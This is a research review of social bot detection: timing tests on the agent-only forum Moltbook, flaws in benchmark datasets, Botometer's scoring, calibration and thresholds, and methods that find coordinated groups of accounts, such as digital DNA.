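AI agents can write their own posts, but people still make many of the decisions. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, admits only AI agents. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the agents' operators write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some probably give their agents much more freedom than others do. Operators could also prompt an agent to post something specific. The security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

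Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents under close human direction. Many run on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a fixed cycle, typically every four hours or more. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 means regular posting, which suggests that the agent follows its schedule, while a ratio above 1.0 suggests that a person keeps intervening. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0, and the rest were in between.

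Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that attentive people ran them, but the outage itself can also make timing irregular. An agent that posts every four hours, 20 times, and then has one 44-hour gap would score above 1.4 unless the calculation excludes the outage.

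According to *Autoreflection* (2026), an agent may also post off schedule because someone mentioned it, a request failed and ran again, or its owner's laptop shut down. Irregular posting is therefore only weak evidence of a person, although posting on the exact minute around the clock for a week is strong evidence of software. Estimates of human control also vary with the timing test used. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a set of four warning signs flags 8.8% of a group of Moltbook agents as possibly under human control, while the 1.0 cut-off flags 20.1% of the same group.

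### Why the type decides the method

Stieglitz and colleagues asked whether different kinds of bot need different detection techniques. They seem to, because they leave different traces. Suppose a candidate buys 10,000 fake followers and hires 200 amplifiers. A program that looks for accounts reposting the same posts within seconds of one another may find most of the amplifiers, but it will find none of the followers if they never repost. The evidence against the followers is in the follow lists, which might show thousands of new accounts following the candidate in the same week.

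Other methods also miss some types of account. A search for duplicate text works on old-fashioned spambots but not on accounts that use a language model to word every reply differently. A test for regular timing can find an agent on a four-hour cycle, but it would miss Grimme's bots, which varied their timing on purpose, and even @EMSC, whose posts follow earthquakes. Some networks also spread their activity across several types. The accounts in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) averaged 25.6% original posts, 36.1% replies and 38.4% reposts or quotes, so a detector that examined only reposts would have ignored more than half of their posts.

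The choice of method also limits what a researcher can conclude from finding nothing. A researcher who finds no synchronised reposting around the candidate has some reason to think that amplifiers are rare there, but no evidence about how many of the candidate's followers are fake.

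## Labelled accounts and the limits of benchmark datasets

Every method of finding bots needs some accounts already known to be bots or humans. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort accounts into bots and humans, needs them for training, and a method that looks for groups needs them to check its results. Outsiders cannot see who runs an account, so they have to label it by other means. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 28 datasets that researchers reuse for this purpose and found 58 papers that relied on at least one of them. The datasets' creators identified bots in several ways, each of which misses some kinds.

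### Where labels come from

For most of the 28 datasets, a researcher or a hired crowdworker looked at each account and labelled it. Nasim, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Detection of Content Polluters in Partially Observable Twitter Networks*, asked three Twitter users to do this and recorded how they decided. All three treated links to known spam sites as a sign of a bot, and original comments or conversation as a sign of a person. Otherwise they relied on cues such as follower ratios and profile pictures. "This was a really hard task," one of them wrote. The same person noticed only partway through that a group of accounts had all posted the same content, and had probably missed some of them. All three struggled with accounts in other languages, even with automatic translation.

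Labellers who look at one account at a time will tend to miss bots that stand out only as a group, and bots that post human-written text, like those in the Pro7 experiment. Fake followers that never post give them almost nothing to read. Platform staff face similar difficulties. Twitter described a team that had to distinguish automated accounts from people paid to behave like bots and from people who merely resembled them, sometimes with help from investigative journalists.

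The dataset botwiki-2019 contains accounts that state they are automated, such as those that post computer-generated art. Its labels are about as reliable as labels get, but it includes no bots that hide their automation. Researchers have also bought fake followers from online sellers, which provides examples of only that type. A few of those labels may be wrong, because some of the accounts sold belong to real people.

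A honeypot is a fake account that a researcher sets up as a trap and leaves mostly idle. Real people have little reason to contact it, so the researcher treats any account that does as malicious. The trap attracts bots that approach strangers, but it will rarely catch scrapers, bots that amplify one politician, or bots that look for popular posts to reply to.

A platform's own suspensions provide another kind of label, but they miss any bot the platform has not caught. Nasim and colleagues developed a method that flagged 849 accounts in Australian tweets from 2015 and 2016 as bots that hijack discussions for politics or advertising. By April 2017 Twitter had suspended 153 of them, or 18%. The other 696 were not necessarily bots, since the method matched the hand labels on only 57% of the test accounts. Platforms also suspend people for reasons unrelated to automation.

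The labels that take the least work come from rules of thumb. In the yang-2013 dataset, accounts that had posted links from public blacklists count as spambots, and accounts from the same search that had not posted such links count as genuine. A spambot whose links had not yet reached a blacklist was therefore labelled genuine. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, gathered over a million "real users" by starting from one real person and adding the accounts that each user followed, for up to four steps. They assumed that real people seldom follow bots, but the Pro7 bots quickly attracted human followers.

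### How well people label

Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, measured the accuracy of their labellers on the Chinese platform Weibo. They recruited 315 people, gave them written criteria, and asked each to label 1,000 accounts plus 20 obvious cases included as a hidden test. The 300 people who passed the test got 93.75% of the obvious cases right on average. Three people labelled each ordinary account, and they agreed much less. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.43. Wan and colleagues used the majority vote as the label, which does not show whether the majority was right. Even high agreement would not show this, because labellers can share a mistake, such as distrusting every account with few followers.

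People do worse when they have less information. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants who knew that bots were present saw short sets of replies and clicked on those they thought a bot had written. They were right 42% of the time. Practice may help. According to *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), people who gave more of their own likes and follows to bots were better at detecting them, while receiving likes and follows from bots had weak and inconsistent effects.

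A labeller's politics can matter too. For *Disagree?* (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were humans or bots. They expected people to see a bot more readily when an ambiguous account held opposing political views. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) point out in *You are a Bot!* that this bias did not hold for the main set of participants, only for the more experienced Twitter users. This is still a problem for datasets, because researchers prefer labellers who know the platform well. A University of Duisburg-Essen press release (2021) had reported the bias as a general finding, with Democrats suspecting Republican content and vice versa. It added that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they had already formed. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a separate study of US voters, also found that partisanship distorts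 people's ability to identify bots.

Assenmacher and colleagues asked whether accusations by ordinary users could serve as labels. They collected 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot" and trained a language model to identify those that accused someone of being a bot. The model found about 9 million. Until 2016, the words used most similarly to "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine", but from 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest topics in which accusations arose were political. Among pairs of US users whose politics the researchers could estimate, the accuser was usually on the left and the accused on the right.

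They also looked up Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two different people had called bots. If accusers recognised automation, accounts with more accusers should have had higher scores. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was only 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards. Botometer also makes mistakes, so these low figures do not prove that the accusers were wrong. The change in vocabulary does not depend on Botometer, though, and is good evidence that many people now use "bot" as an insult. A dataset built from such accusations would contain many human users who had argued about vaccines.

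### One question that separates bots from humans

Hays and colleagues wanted to know why detectors score so well on existing datasets when bot detection is supposed to be hard. They used decision trees, which sort accounts with a series of yes-or-no questions, and allowed at most four questions per account. They compared the trees with the best published result on each dataset.

The dataset cresci-2017 has 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans, so a program that called every account a bot would reach an accuracy of 0.76. A decision tree with one test, whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", reached 0.98. The researchers looked at several of the human accounts and found that each had tweeted the word and then received an automated reply asking about the person's situation. Cresci and colleagues later confirmed that the accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters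 through Twitter, although the dataset had presented them as a random sample of users who proved they were human by answering a question. A detector trained on this data could score almost perfectly by learning to recognise people who had written about an earthquake.

Other datasets had similar flaws. Two questions were enough to score 0.91 on caverlee-2011, and the one about the account's creation date was important. Researchers had caught the spambots in honeypots over about eight months from December 2009, and few of the bots were more than a month old when collection began. On twibot-2020, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account was enough to score 0.82. Its makers had started from well-known verified users and collected the accounts around them. They automatically labelled verified accounts human, but dropped other accounts if the crowdworkers disagreed too much.

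The table shows six of the datasets. The last column comes from a different test, in which Hays and colleagues trained a larger model on the other datasets and tested it on the one left out. This column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans labelled correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Dataset | Where the bot labels came from | Small tree | Best published | Balanced accuracy when left out |
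|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Hand labels and purchased followers | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| caverlee-2011 | Honeypots | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| twibot-2020 | Crowdworkers | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| yang-2013 | Links on blacklists | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| gilani-2017 | Hand labels | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | Hand labels, guided by repost timing | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The small tree did much worse than the best published model on rtbust-2019, but probably for a similar reason. The labellers had identified those bots by the suspicious timing of their reposts, and the trees had no timing data. A simple rule about timing might well have closed most of the gap.

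### Testing on bots the detector has not seen

Rules learned from one dataset often fail on another, which suggests that bots are not simple to recognise. Hays and colleagues trained models on each dataset in turn and tested them on the others, using the number of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. Most did no better than guessing, and some did worse, which can happen when the bots are the busiest accounts in one dataset and the quietest in another. Training on all the datasets but one helped little, with balanced accuracy on the excluded dataset between 0.52 and 0.62 in seven of ten cases. The three better results, from 0.77 to 0.84, involved datasets that shared accounts with the training data or that the same research groups had made by similar methods.

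These models used only a few account statistics, so a detector that also analyses posts might work better on other datasets. But Hays and colleagues got much the same results when they used every feature that each pair of datasets had in common.

Datasets of the same type of bot also differ. A small decision tree could identify which of seven datasets a spambot came from 97% of the time. The spammers in one dataset tweeted in Italian, and those in another had liked several tweets, while other spammers had not. Human accounts differed between datasets too. A decision tree identified which of six datasets a human account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with less than 0.17 for guessing.

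Echeverría and colleagues had reached a similar result five years earlier with a test they called LOBO, for "leave one botnet out". They combined about 20 groups of bots, including fake followers, job-offer spammers and a botnet that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. Their best classifier was 97.8% accurate when trained on all the groups. They then took 500 bots from each of the larger groups, removed one group at a time from the training data, and measured how many of its bots the classifier still caught. They repeated this 100 times for each group.

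On average, the classifier caught 57.5% of bots, but results varied widely between groups. It found 98% of a phishing botnet it had never seen, 2% of a group that spammed job offers, and 0.7% of one group of social spambots, which imitate real users. A few examples sometimes helped greatly. After the classifier was given eight of the 500 job-offer spammers, its recall on the others rose from 4% to 85%. For bots caught in honeypots, 256 examples raised recall only from 80% to 84%, possibly because a honeypot collects bots with little in common.

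### The reply from the datasets' makers

Cresci and colleagues object to several parts of the criticism. All six have a stake in the dispute, because four helped make cresci-2017 and the other two, Yang and Menczer, helped build Botometer. Some of their arguments are nonetheless right.

They mainly argue that accounts in a botnet naturally resemble each other and differ from everyone else, because one operator creates them for one purpose. Even a fairly drawn sample of them will therefore be easy to separate from humans. The job-offer spammers in the LOBO test fit this argument well, since eight of them were enough to identify most of the rest. Cresci and colleagues add that a complete dataset is impossible, because it would need a random sample of all bots, but operators hide their accounts and nobody knows how many undiscovered botnets exist.

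This explains the quirks of the bots but not those of the humans. The genuine accounts in cresci-2017 all tweeted "earthquake" because of where the researchers had found them. The rule in twibot-2020 that verified accounts are human was likewise a choice made in building the dataset. More careful sampling could have avoided both problems even if no one had found any hidden botnets.

The second objection is that Hays and colleagues compared trivial decision trees, trained and tested on the same dataset, with general detectors built for many kinds of bot. Cresci and colleagues also consider it unfair to use a feature such as verification, which had helped to decide the labels. This would be a strong objection if Hays and colleagues had offered their trees as better detectors, but they state that the trees are not useful for detecting bots. They used them to show that a high score on these datasets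 is weak evidence that a detector works well, so they were looking for features that leak the label. On cresci-2017, they compared their tree with a neural network that had scored almost perfectly on that same dataset.

Cresci and colleagues' objection about scope is stronger. Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers that learn from labelled accounts, so their results provide little evidence about methods that search for groups of accounts acting together. Those methods do not need labels for training, although researchers still need some to check whether the flagged groups contain bots. Cresci and colleagues also accuse Hays and colleagues of ignoring earlier work on these limits, including LOBO. That is largely unfair, because Hays and colleagues cite LOBO, repeat its test, and note that specialists do not consider the problem solved.

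Despite the tone of the dispute, the two sides partly agree. Cresci and colleagues accept that accuracy on a held-out part of a known dataset is only a proxy for accuracy on unknown bots, and they want developers to test on bots with different characteristics. Whichever side is right, a near-perfect score on one of these datasets is not enough to show that a detector works elsewhere, and a small decision tree is an easy way to check whether a new dataset has a giveaway like "earthquake". Better datasets would help, but they would not show how a detector performs on a botnet nobody has found.

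### What data researchers can get now

Replacing the old datasets has become harder. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, Reddit restricted its free access, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. According to Cresci and colleagues, this hardly affects bot operators, who can run accounts directly from cheap or virtual phones. Ng and Carley calculated that collecting their 5 billion tweets again at X's 2025 price of $5,000 a month for 1 million tweets would take about 416 years and cost $25 million. The tweets would also come without labels, and any program trained on Ng and Carley's BotHunter labels would inherit that detector's mistakes.

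Datasets also become less complete as they age. Some contain only account numbers, so later researchers must download the accounts themselves. Hays and colleagues left out two such datasets because too much time had passed. When Echeverría and colleagues tried to collect one set of spambots, Twitter had already suspended all but one of the accounts. The bots that remain available are therefore the ones that the platform missed or tolerated. Even in a new dataset, the accounts usually predate publication by a few years.

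The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have opened programmes for this. Cresci and colleagues describe these programmes as much more limited than the access researchers had before, with strict and opaque reviews of applications. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but they have fewer users, and reliable labels are hard to get there too.

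The newer datasets cover other platforms. Sun and colleagues' dataset covers Reddit, though most of its bots are helpful. Wan and colleagues' Weibo dataset, MISBOT, is much larger, with 65,749 accounts labelled as bots and 345,886 as genuine. A set of detectors assigned these labels after being trained on a separate random sample, which people had labelled by majority vote. The combined detectors matched the human labels on 85% of test accounts. An expert then checked 50 of the accounts labelled as bots and 50 of those labelled as genuine, and the level of agreement implies that the expert and the detectors differed on about 13 of the 100.

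MISBOT also omits inactive accounts, because the labellers had too few posts to judge them by. This removed more than half of the 100,000 accounts in the original random sample, probably including most of the fake followers.

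## Scoring accounts one at a time

A supervised detector learns from accounts labelled as bots or humans, then scores one new account at a time by comparing it with those accounts. The main example is Botometer, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) describes it as by far the most used tool in studies of Twitter bots. By 2022, Botometer was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for researchers.

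### From a profile to a score

An invented account, @dan_mpls84620, is 40 days old, has posted 2,400 times, follows 1,900 accounts and has 60 followers. If someone had typed its name into the original Botometer, the program would have requested the account's 200 most recent tweets, and other people's tweets mentioning it, from Twitter's API. At 60 posts a day, 200 tweets cover just over three days, so the score would describe what the account did this week. For a person who posts twice a week, 200 tweets go back almost two years.

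The program then turns these data into more than 1,000 features. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age or whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the account's friends, its network of reposts and mentions, the timing of its posts, and the language (for example, the number of adjectives) and emotional tone of its tweets. The language and tone features work only in English, so Botometer also gives a second score that leaves them out.

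Many features are simple ratios. Lopez-Joya and colleagues collected dozens of features from earlier papers, and several are easy to compute for @dan_mpls84620. Its posts divided by its age in days is 60, and its followers divided by the accounts it follows is 0.03. Other features record how many digits the name contains, which is five here, and whether it contains the word "bot", which this one doesn't.

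The features go into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the training accounts and considers only a random part of the features for each test, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. One tree might check whether an account posts more than 50 times a day, then whether it has fewer than one follower for every ten accounts it follows, and vote "bot" if both are true. Another might use the account's adjectives and vote "human". If 67 of 100 trees vote "bot", the raw score is 0.67.

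That number does not mean that the account has a 67% chance of being a bot, or that software does 67% of its posting. Both misreadings were common among Botometer's users, according to *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019). Most raw scores also fell near the middle of the range, which made the results look inconclusive for nearly every account.

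### Turning the score into a probability

Calibration adjusts the scores so that users can read them as probabilities. Botometer used Platt's scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of labelled accounts:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the raw score, and the labelled data determine *a* and *b*. For example, with *a* = 8 and *b* = −4, a raw score of 0.67 becomes 0.80. The curve doesn't change the order of the accounts, so the AUC stays the same.

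A calibrated score of 0.80 means 80% of the accounts with that score in the calibration data were bots. According to Yang and colleagues, about half of the accounts in Botometer's data were bots. On a platform where bots are rarer, an account with the same score is less likely to be a bot. Suppose 4% of all bots and 1% of all humans score close to 0.80, while 2% of each group score close to 0.50. The table applies these rates to 10,000 accounts.

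| Calibrated score | Bots in the population | Bots with this score | Humans with this score | Chance of being a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 15% | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 15% | 60 | 85 | 41% |

A score of 0.50 fits bots and humans equally well, so it leaves the starting estimate of 15% unchanged. If half of the calibration accounts were bots, the corrected probability is *cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *c* is the calibrated score and *p* is the prevalence. For @dan_mpls84620, which scored 0.80, this gives about 41%, so the account is more likely to be a person than a bot.

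In 2018 Botometer gained its own version of this correction, the complete automation probability:

P(bot | *S*) = 0.15 × P(*S* | bot) / [0.15 × P(*S* | bot) + 0.85 × P(*S* | human)]

P(*S* | bot) is how often labelled bots receive the score *S*, P(*S* | human) is the same for labelled humans, and 0.15 is the assumed prevalence. The formula uses the raw score without the S-shaped curve. Botometer's makers instead fitted two curves, one to the scores of labelled bots and one to those of labelled humans. If all the curves fitted perfectly, both methods would give the same answer.

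Unlike the simple correction, the second method does not depend on the proportion of bots in the labelled data. This is a practical advantage because that proportion is uncertain. Yang and colleagues describe their training data as roughly half bots, but the datasets they list add up to 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans. If they calibrated on all of these accounts, an account scoring 0.50 on a platform with 15% bots would have about a 9% chance of being a bot, and one scoring 0.80 would have about a 28% chance.

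Both methods still require a guess at the prevalence of bots. The 41% chance that @dan_mpls84620 is a bot assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. That chance would be 17% if the prevalence were 5%, and 63% if it were 30%. Botometer's 15% comes from a 2017 study that used Botometer itself to classify nearly 14 million accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. The tool used 15% for every account, although a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher figure.

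The probability is also easy to misread, even for experts. The 2019 formula gives the chance that an account with exactly the score *S* is a bot, while *Botometer 101* describes it as the chance for an account with that score or a higher one. In its example, a raw score of 0.96 has an automation probability of 90%. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer write that a threshold of 0.96 would then have a false positive rate of 10%, but 10% is the share of flagged accounts that belong to humans. If 15% of accounts are bots, the false positive rate in this example is at most 2%.

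### Where to put the threshold

Botometer scores accounts but does not classify them as bots or humans, so researchers who want to count bots have to choose a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that the Pew Research Center had used 0.43 in a study of links on Twitter and that Keller and Klinger had used 0.76 in a study of German parties' followers. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 on the automation probability. *Botometer 101* gives 0.5 as the most common choice and mentions studies that used 0.7 and 0.8.

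A threshold of 0.43 or 0.5 would classify @dan_mpls84620 as a bot. A threshold of 0.76 would classify it as a bot by its calibrated score but as a human by its raw score. The 0.25 rule would also classify it as a bot, although its automation probability would be only about 41%. Botometer estimates that three in four accounts with an automation probability of exactly 0.25 belong to people.

A higher threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged, but what it costs in missed bots depends on the type of bot. Ferrara reproduces results from a 2022 test of Botometer on several collections of labelled bots:

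| Bots | Share caught at 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that declare themselves (botwiki) | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Purchased fake followers | 80% | 41% | 33% |
| Mixed bots (twibot-2020) | 30% | 18% | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes few of the self-declared bots but more than half of the fake followers that Botometer had detected. A researcher who raised it to be careful would underestimate how common fake followers are.

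A high threshold suits suspensions and public accusations. It also suits studies of what bots post, because a few very active humans misclassified as bots could skew the results. A low threshold is good enough for cleaning a dataset but harder to justify in a headline about how many bots there are.

The choice of threshold can reverse a finding. For *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer collected 2,000 tweets about each of three topics: the cryptocurrencies SHIB and FLOKI, and Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple, but with 0.7 they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. Many accounts tweeting about the cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, while more of those tweeting about Apple scored close to 1. The tutorial recommends comparing whole distributions of scores where possible. For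 studies that need a threshold, it recommends labeling some accounts from the study's own data by hand and picking the value that works best on them, or at least repeating the analysis with several values.

Another solution is to leave doubtful cases undecided. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) uses two cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.65, and a third category, "unknown". It counts an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one of several separately trained models flag it. This should reduce the number of accounts wrongly labelled as bots, but the models' results are not fully independent of Botometer's if they were all trained on the same public datasets.

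### What each version of Botometer changed

| Version | Start | Main change | AUC reported by its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BotOrNot) | May 2014 | 1,150 features; bots caught in honeypots | 0.95 |
| 2 | May 2016 | Added accounts labelled by hand | 0.90–0.94 |
| 3 | May 2018 | 1,209 features; five more datasets; calibration and automation probability | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2020 | Separate classifiers for different types of bot | 0.99 |

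*BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first version served over a million requests in less than two years. Each later version learned from more kinds of bot. Version 3 also had new features aimed at political operations. One compared a profile's time zone with those of its followers, so that an account on US Eastern time with an audience in Moscow would look suspicious. Another looked for signs of mass deletion, such as a recent rate of 500 tweets a day from an account that had averaged one a day over five years. Twitter later stopped providing time zones and some language data, so the model lost 49 features.

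The AUC column is a historical record and does not rank the versions, because the developers tested each version on accounts from the same datasets they trained it on, and those datasets changed. Version 4, for example, dropped the honeypot bots used in version 1. In a direct comparison on the same data, the new design scored 0.96 and the old one 0.97, but the new design did better on datasets it had not been trained on.

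In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest on one dataset and tested it on another. Humans still got low bot scores, but so did many bots. This happened because people behave similarly across datasets, while different types of bots have different distinguishing features. The most useful feature was adjective use for older spambots, the emotional tone of tweets for political spambots, and the ratio of accounts followed to followers for fake followers.

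Version 4 therefore has one general forest, which is the old Botometer, and a specialised forest for each type of bot in its training data. In the experiments that tested the design, the types were simple bots (those caught in honeypots), spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and other bots. Each specialised forest learns from one type of bot and an equal number of humans. Suppose the general forest gives a nearly silent account 0.30, the spam forest 0.15, the political forest 0.40 and the fake-follower forest 0.85. The program converts the general score from 0.30 for "bot" to 0.70 for "human", then takes the largest of the four numbers. That is 0.85, so the account gets a high score and the type "fake follower". Version 3 would have started from 0.30 and probably not flagged the account.

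On six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), rose from 47% to 73%. This average overstates the improvement, because two of the six datasets shared bots with the training data and another had only 27 bots. When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues pooled the test accounts and removed duplicates, the improvement in F1 was smaller, from 73% to 77%. Recall rose from 77% to 86%, and precision stayed at 70%.

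Taking the largest score risks flagging a person who resembles only one type of bot. The new design gave high scores to 332 accounts that were labeled human and that the old design had also classified as human. The team checked 50 of them and decided that most of the labels were out of date, because the accounts had gone quiet, turned to spam or come under the control of other apps.

The full Botometer was also slow. Twitter's limits allowed it to check 43,200 accounts a day with one set of credentials, so a million accounts would take 23 days. BotometerLite, released alongside version 4, uses only the profile data that came with every tweet and could score a million accounts in about three hours. It can also score an old tweet's author from the profile as it stood at the time. Its developers tried every combination of eight candidate training datasets, and the best one used only five, apparently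 because some of the datasets contradict each other.

### Detectors that use other data

BotHunter, the detector behind Ng and Carley's 20% figure, also uses random forests but comes in tiers. The lower tiers need only a post and the account details stored with it, while the higher ones add the account's timeline and then data on its friends. This lets researchers run a lower tier on posts collected years ago, including posts from accounts that Twitter has since suspended, which the full Botometer cannot score.

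Text models classify accounts by what they post. Most are transformers, neural networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its words and their context. A classifier then learns from labelled posts which lists belong to bots. These models capture phrasing and subject matter that a count of adjectives misses, but they do not use information about when an account posts or whom it follows, and they cannot detect fake followers that never post. Some researchers instead ask a chatbot whether an account is a bot, without training it on labelled posts.

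Graph neural networks also use the connections between accounts. Each account starts as a list of numbers that describes its profile and posts. In each round, the network mixes that list with the lists of linked accounts. Some models, such as BotRGCN, treat following and being followed as different kinds of link. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect the friends of its friends. This could expose a silent fake follower if most of its neighbours are also suspicious, but it could count against a real person with many bot followers. The bigger drawback is that network data is slow to collect. Even when Twitter's API was free, collection took so long that many methods could not handle large datasets, according to *Social Bots*.

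### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

The largest common test is TwiBot-22, which has a million Twitter accounts and the links between them. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), a program called Snorkel produces its labels by combining eight hand-crafted sources and seven existing classifiers. A new detector's score therefore depends partly on how well it agrees with older detectors.

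*Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) compares several kinds of detector on four datasets. Its own method counts small patterns of links around an account, such as triangles, and sorts them by whether the other accounts in them are bots or humans. The scores it reports appear to be AUCs.

| Detector | Main data | Cresci-15 | MGTAB | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
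|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer | Over 1,000 features | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| T5 | Text | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.857 |
| BotRGCN | Features, text and links | 0.951 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Link patterns | Links and neighbours' labels | 0.992 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.942 |

Link patterns perform best on every dataset, but using them requires knowing which neighbours are bots, and hardly any accounts on a real platform have labels. Botometer has the same score, 0.810, on three very different datasets, which is odd enough to warrant caution about that row.

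BotRGCN looks much weaker when measured by F1. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) cites published TwiBot-22 results of 0.797 accuracy and 0.575 F1 for BotRGCN, and 0.765 accuracy and 0.429 F1 for RGT, another graph model. A model with a high AUC can still have a low F1 when bots are the minority.

It is hard to say which detector is currently best. According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), state-of-the-art results on TwiBot-22 have been reported for BotBR, a graph system from 2025. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, BotBuster, which combines separate models for different kinds of account data, did best on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011, but that comparison did not include TwiBot-22. Other studies use their own samples, such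 as 30,000 accounts, half of them bots, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the published ones.

### Botometer on today's accounts

The original Botometer relied on Twitter's API and stopped working as designed after X ended free access in 2023. Its replacement, Botometer X, returns archived scores that BotometerLite calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. An account opened after that has no score, and an older one keeps its score even if its owner has since sold it to a bot operator. Two related tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, are unavailable, according to OSoMe's *Archived Projects*. In October 2026, OSoMe (2026) announced updates to its public tools, and a screenshot named "BotometerBlue" suggests that one may be for Bluesky.

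Researchers can still get a new score for an X account if they supply the data themselves, according to the *Botometer Pro Api* entry in Indiana University's data catalogue. At X's 2025 price of $5,000 per million tweets, collecting 200 tweets from an account would cost a dollar, and collecting tweets that mention it would cost extra. The model would still be comparing the account with bots that researchers had collected by 2020, before operators could use today's language models to write replies.

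## Finding groups of accounts that act together

One of the losing candidates for mayor of Rome in 2014 hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts for the campaign. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes accounts with stolen photographs, short biographies and thousands of followers. The accounts posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, and some real users tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate posted a message, all the accounts reposted it within a few minutes.

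A supervised detector, which scores accounts one at a time, caught only 169 of the 991 accounts that labellers had confirmed as bots. It is unremarkable for one person to repost a favourite politician. The firm could give every account a different face and biography, but the accounts were useful to the campaign only if they all reposted the candidate. Even a harmless act can look suspicious when a group of accounts does it. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) notes that people change their usernames for ordinary reasons, but it also reports 23 accounts that took the same username within five days.

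### Digital DNA

Cresci and colleagues turn each account's history into a string of letters, which they call digital DNA. An ordinary post becomes A, a reply C and a repost T, and the letters follow the order of the actions. An account that posts twice, replies once and then reposts something has the string AACT. The string leaves out what the account wrote and the time of each action.

The program then looks for the longest unbroken run of letters that several accounts share. Here are the last ten actions of five invented accounts:

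| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | CATTATTTAT |
| 2 | ATTATTTATA |
| 3 | TATTATTTAT |
| 4 | ACCATCAACC |
| 5 | CCTACAACTA |

Accounts 1, 2 and 3 share the nine-letter run ATTATTTAT, and no two accounts share a longer one. The longest run shared by four accounts has two letters, and the longest shared by all five has one. The lengths for two, three, four and five accounts are therefore 9, 9, 2 and 1. The program cuts at the steepest drop, from 9 to 2, and flags the accounts that share the nine-letter run. It doesn't need labelled accounts, but it can use them to choose a better cut.

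The test used the Rome botnet and a group of 464 bots that advertised products on Amazon, with each group mixed with about as many human accounts. Without labels, the method found 963 of the 991 Rome bots (97%) and wrongly flagged 18 of 942 human accounts. It found 398 of the Amazon bots (86%) and flagged no human accounts. The supervised detector found 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon bots.

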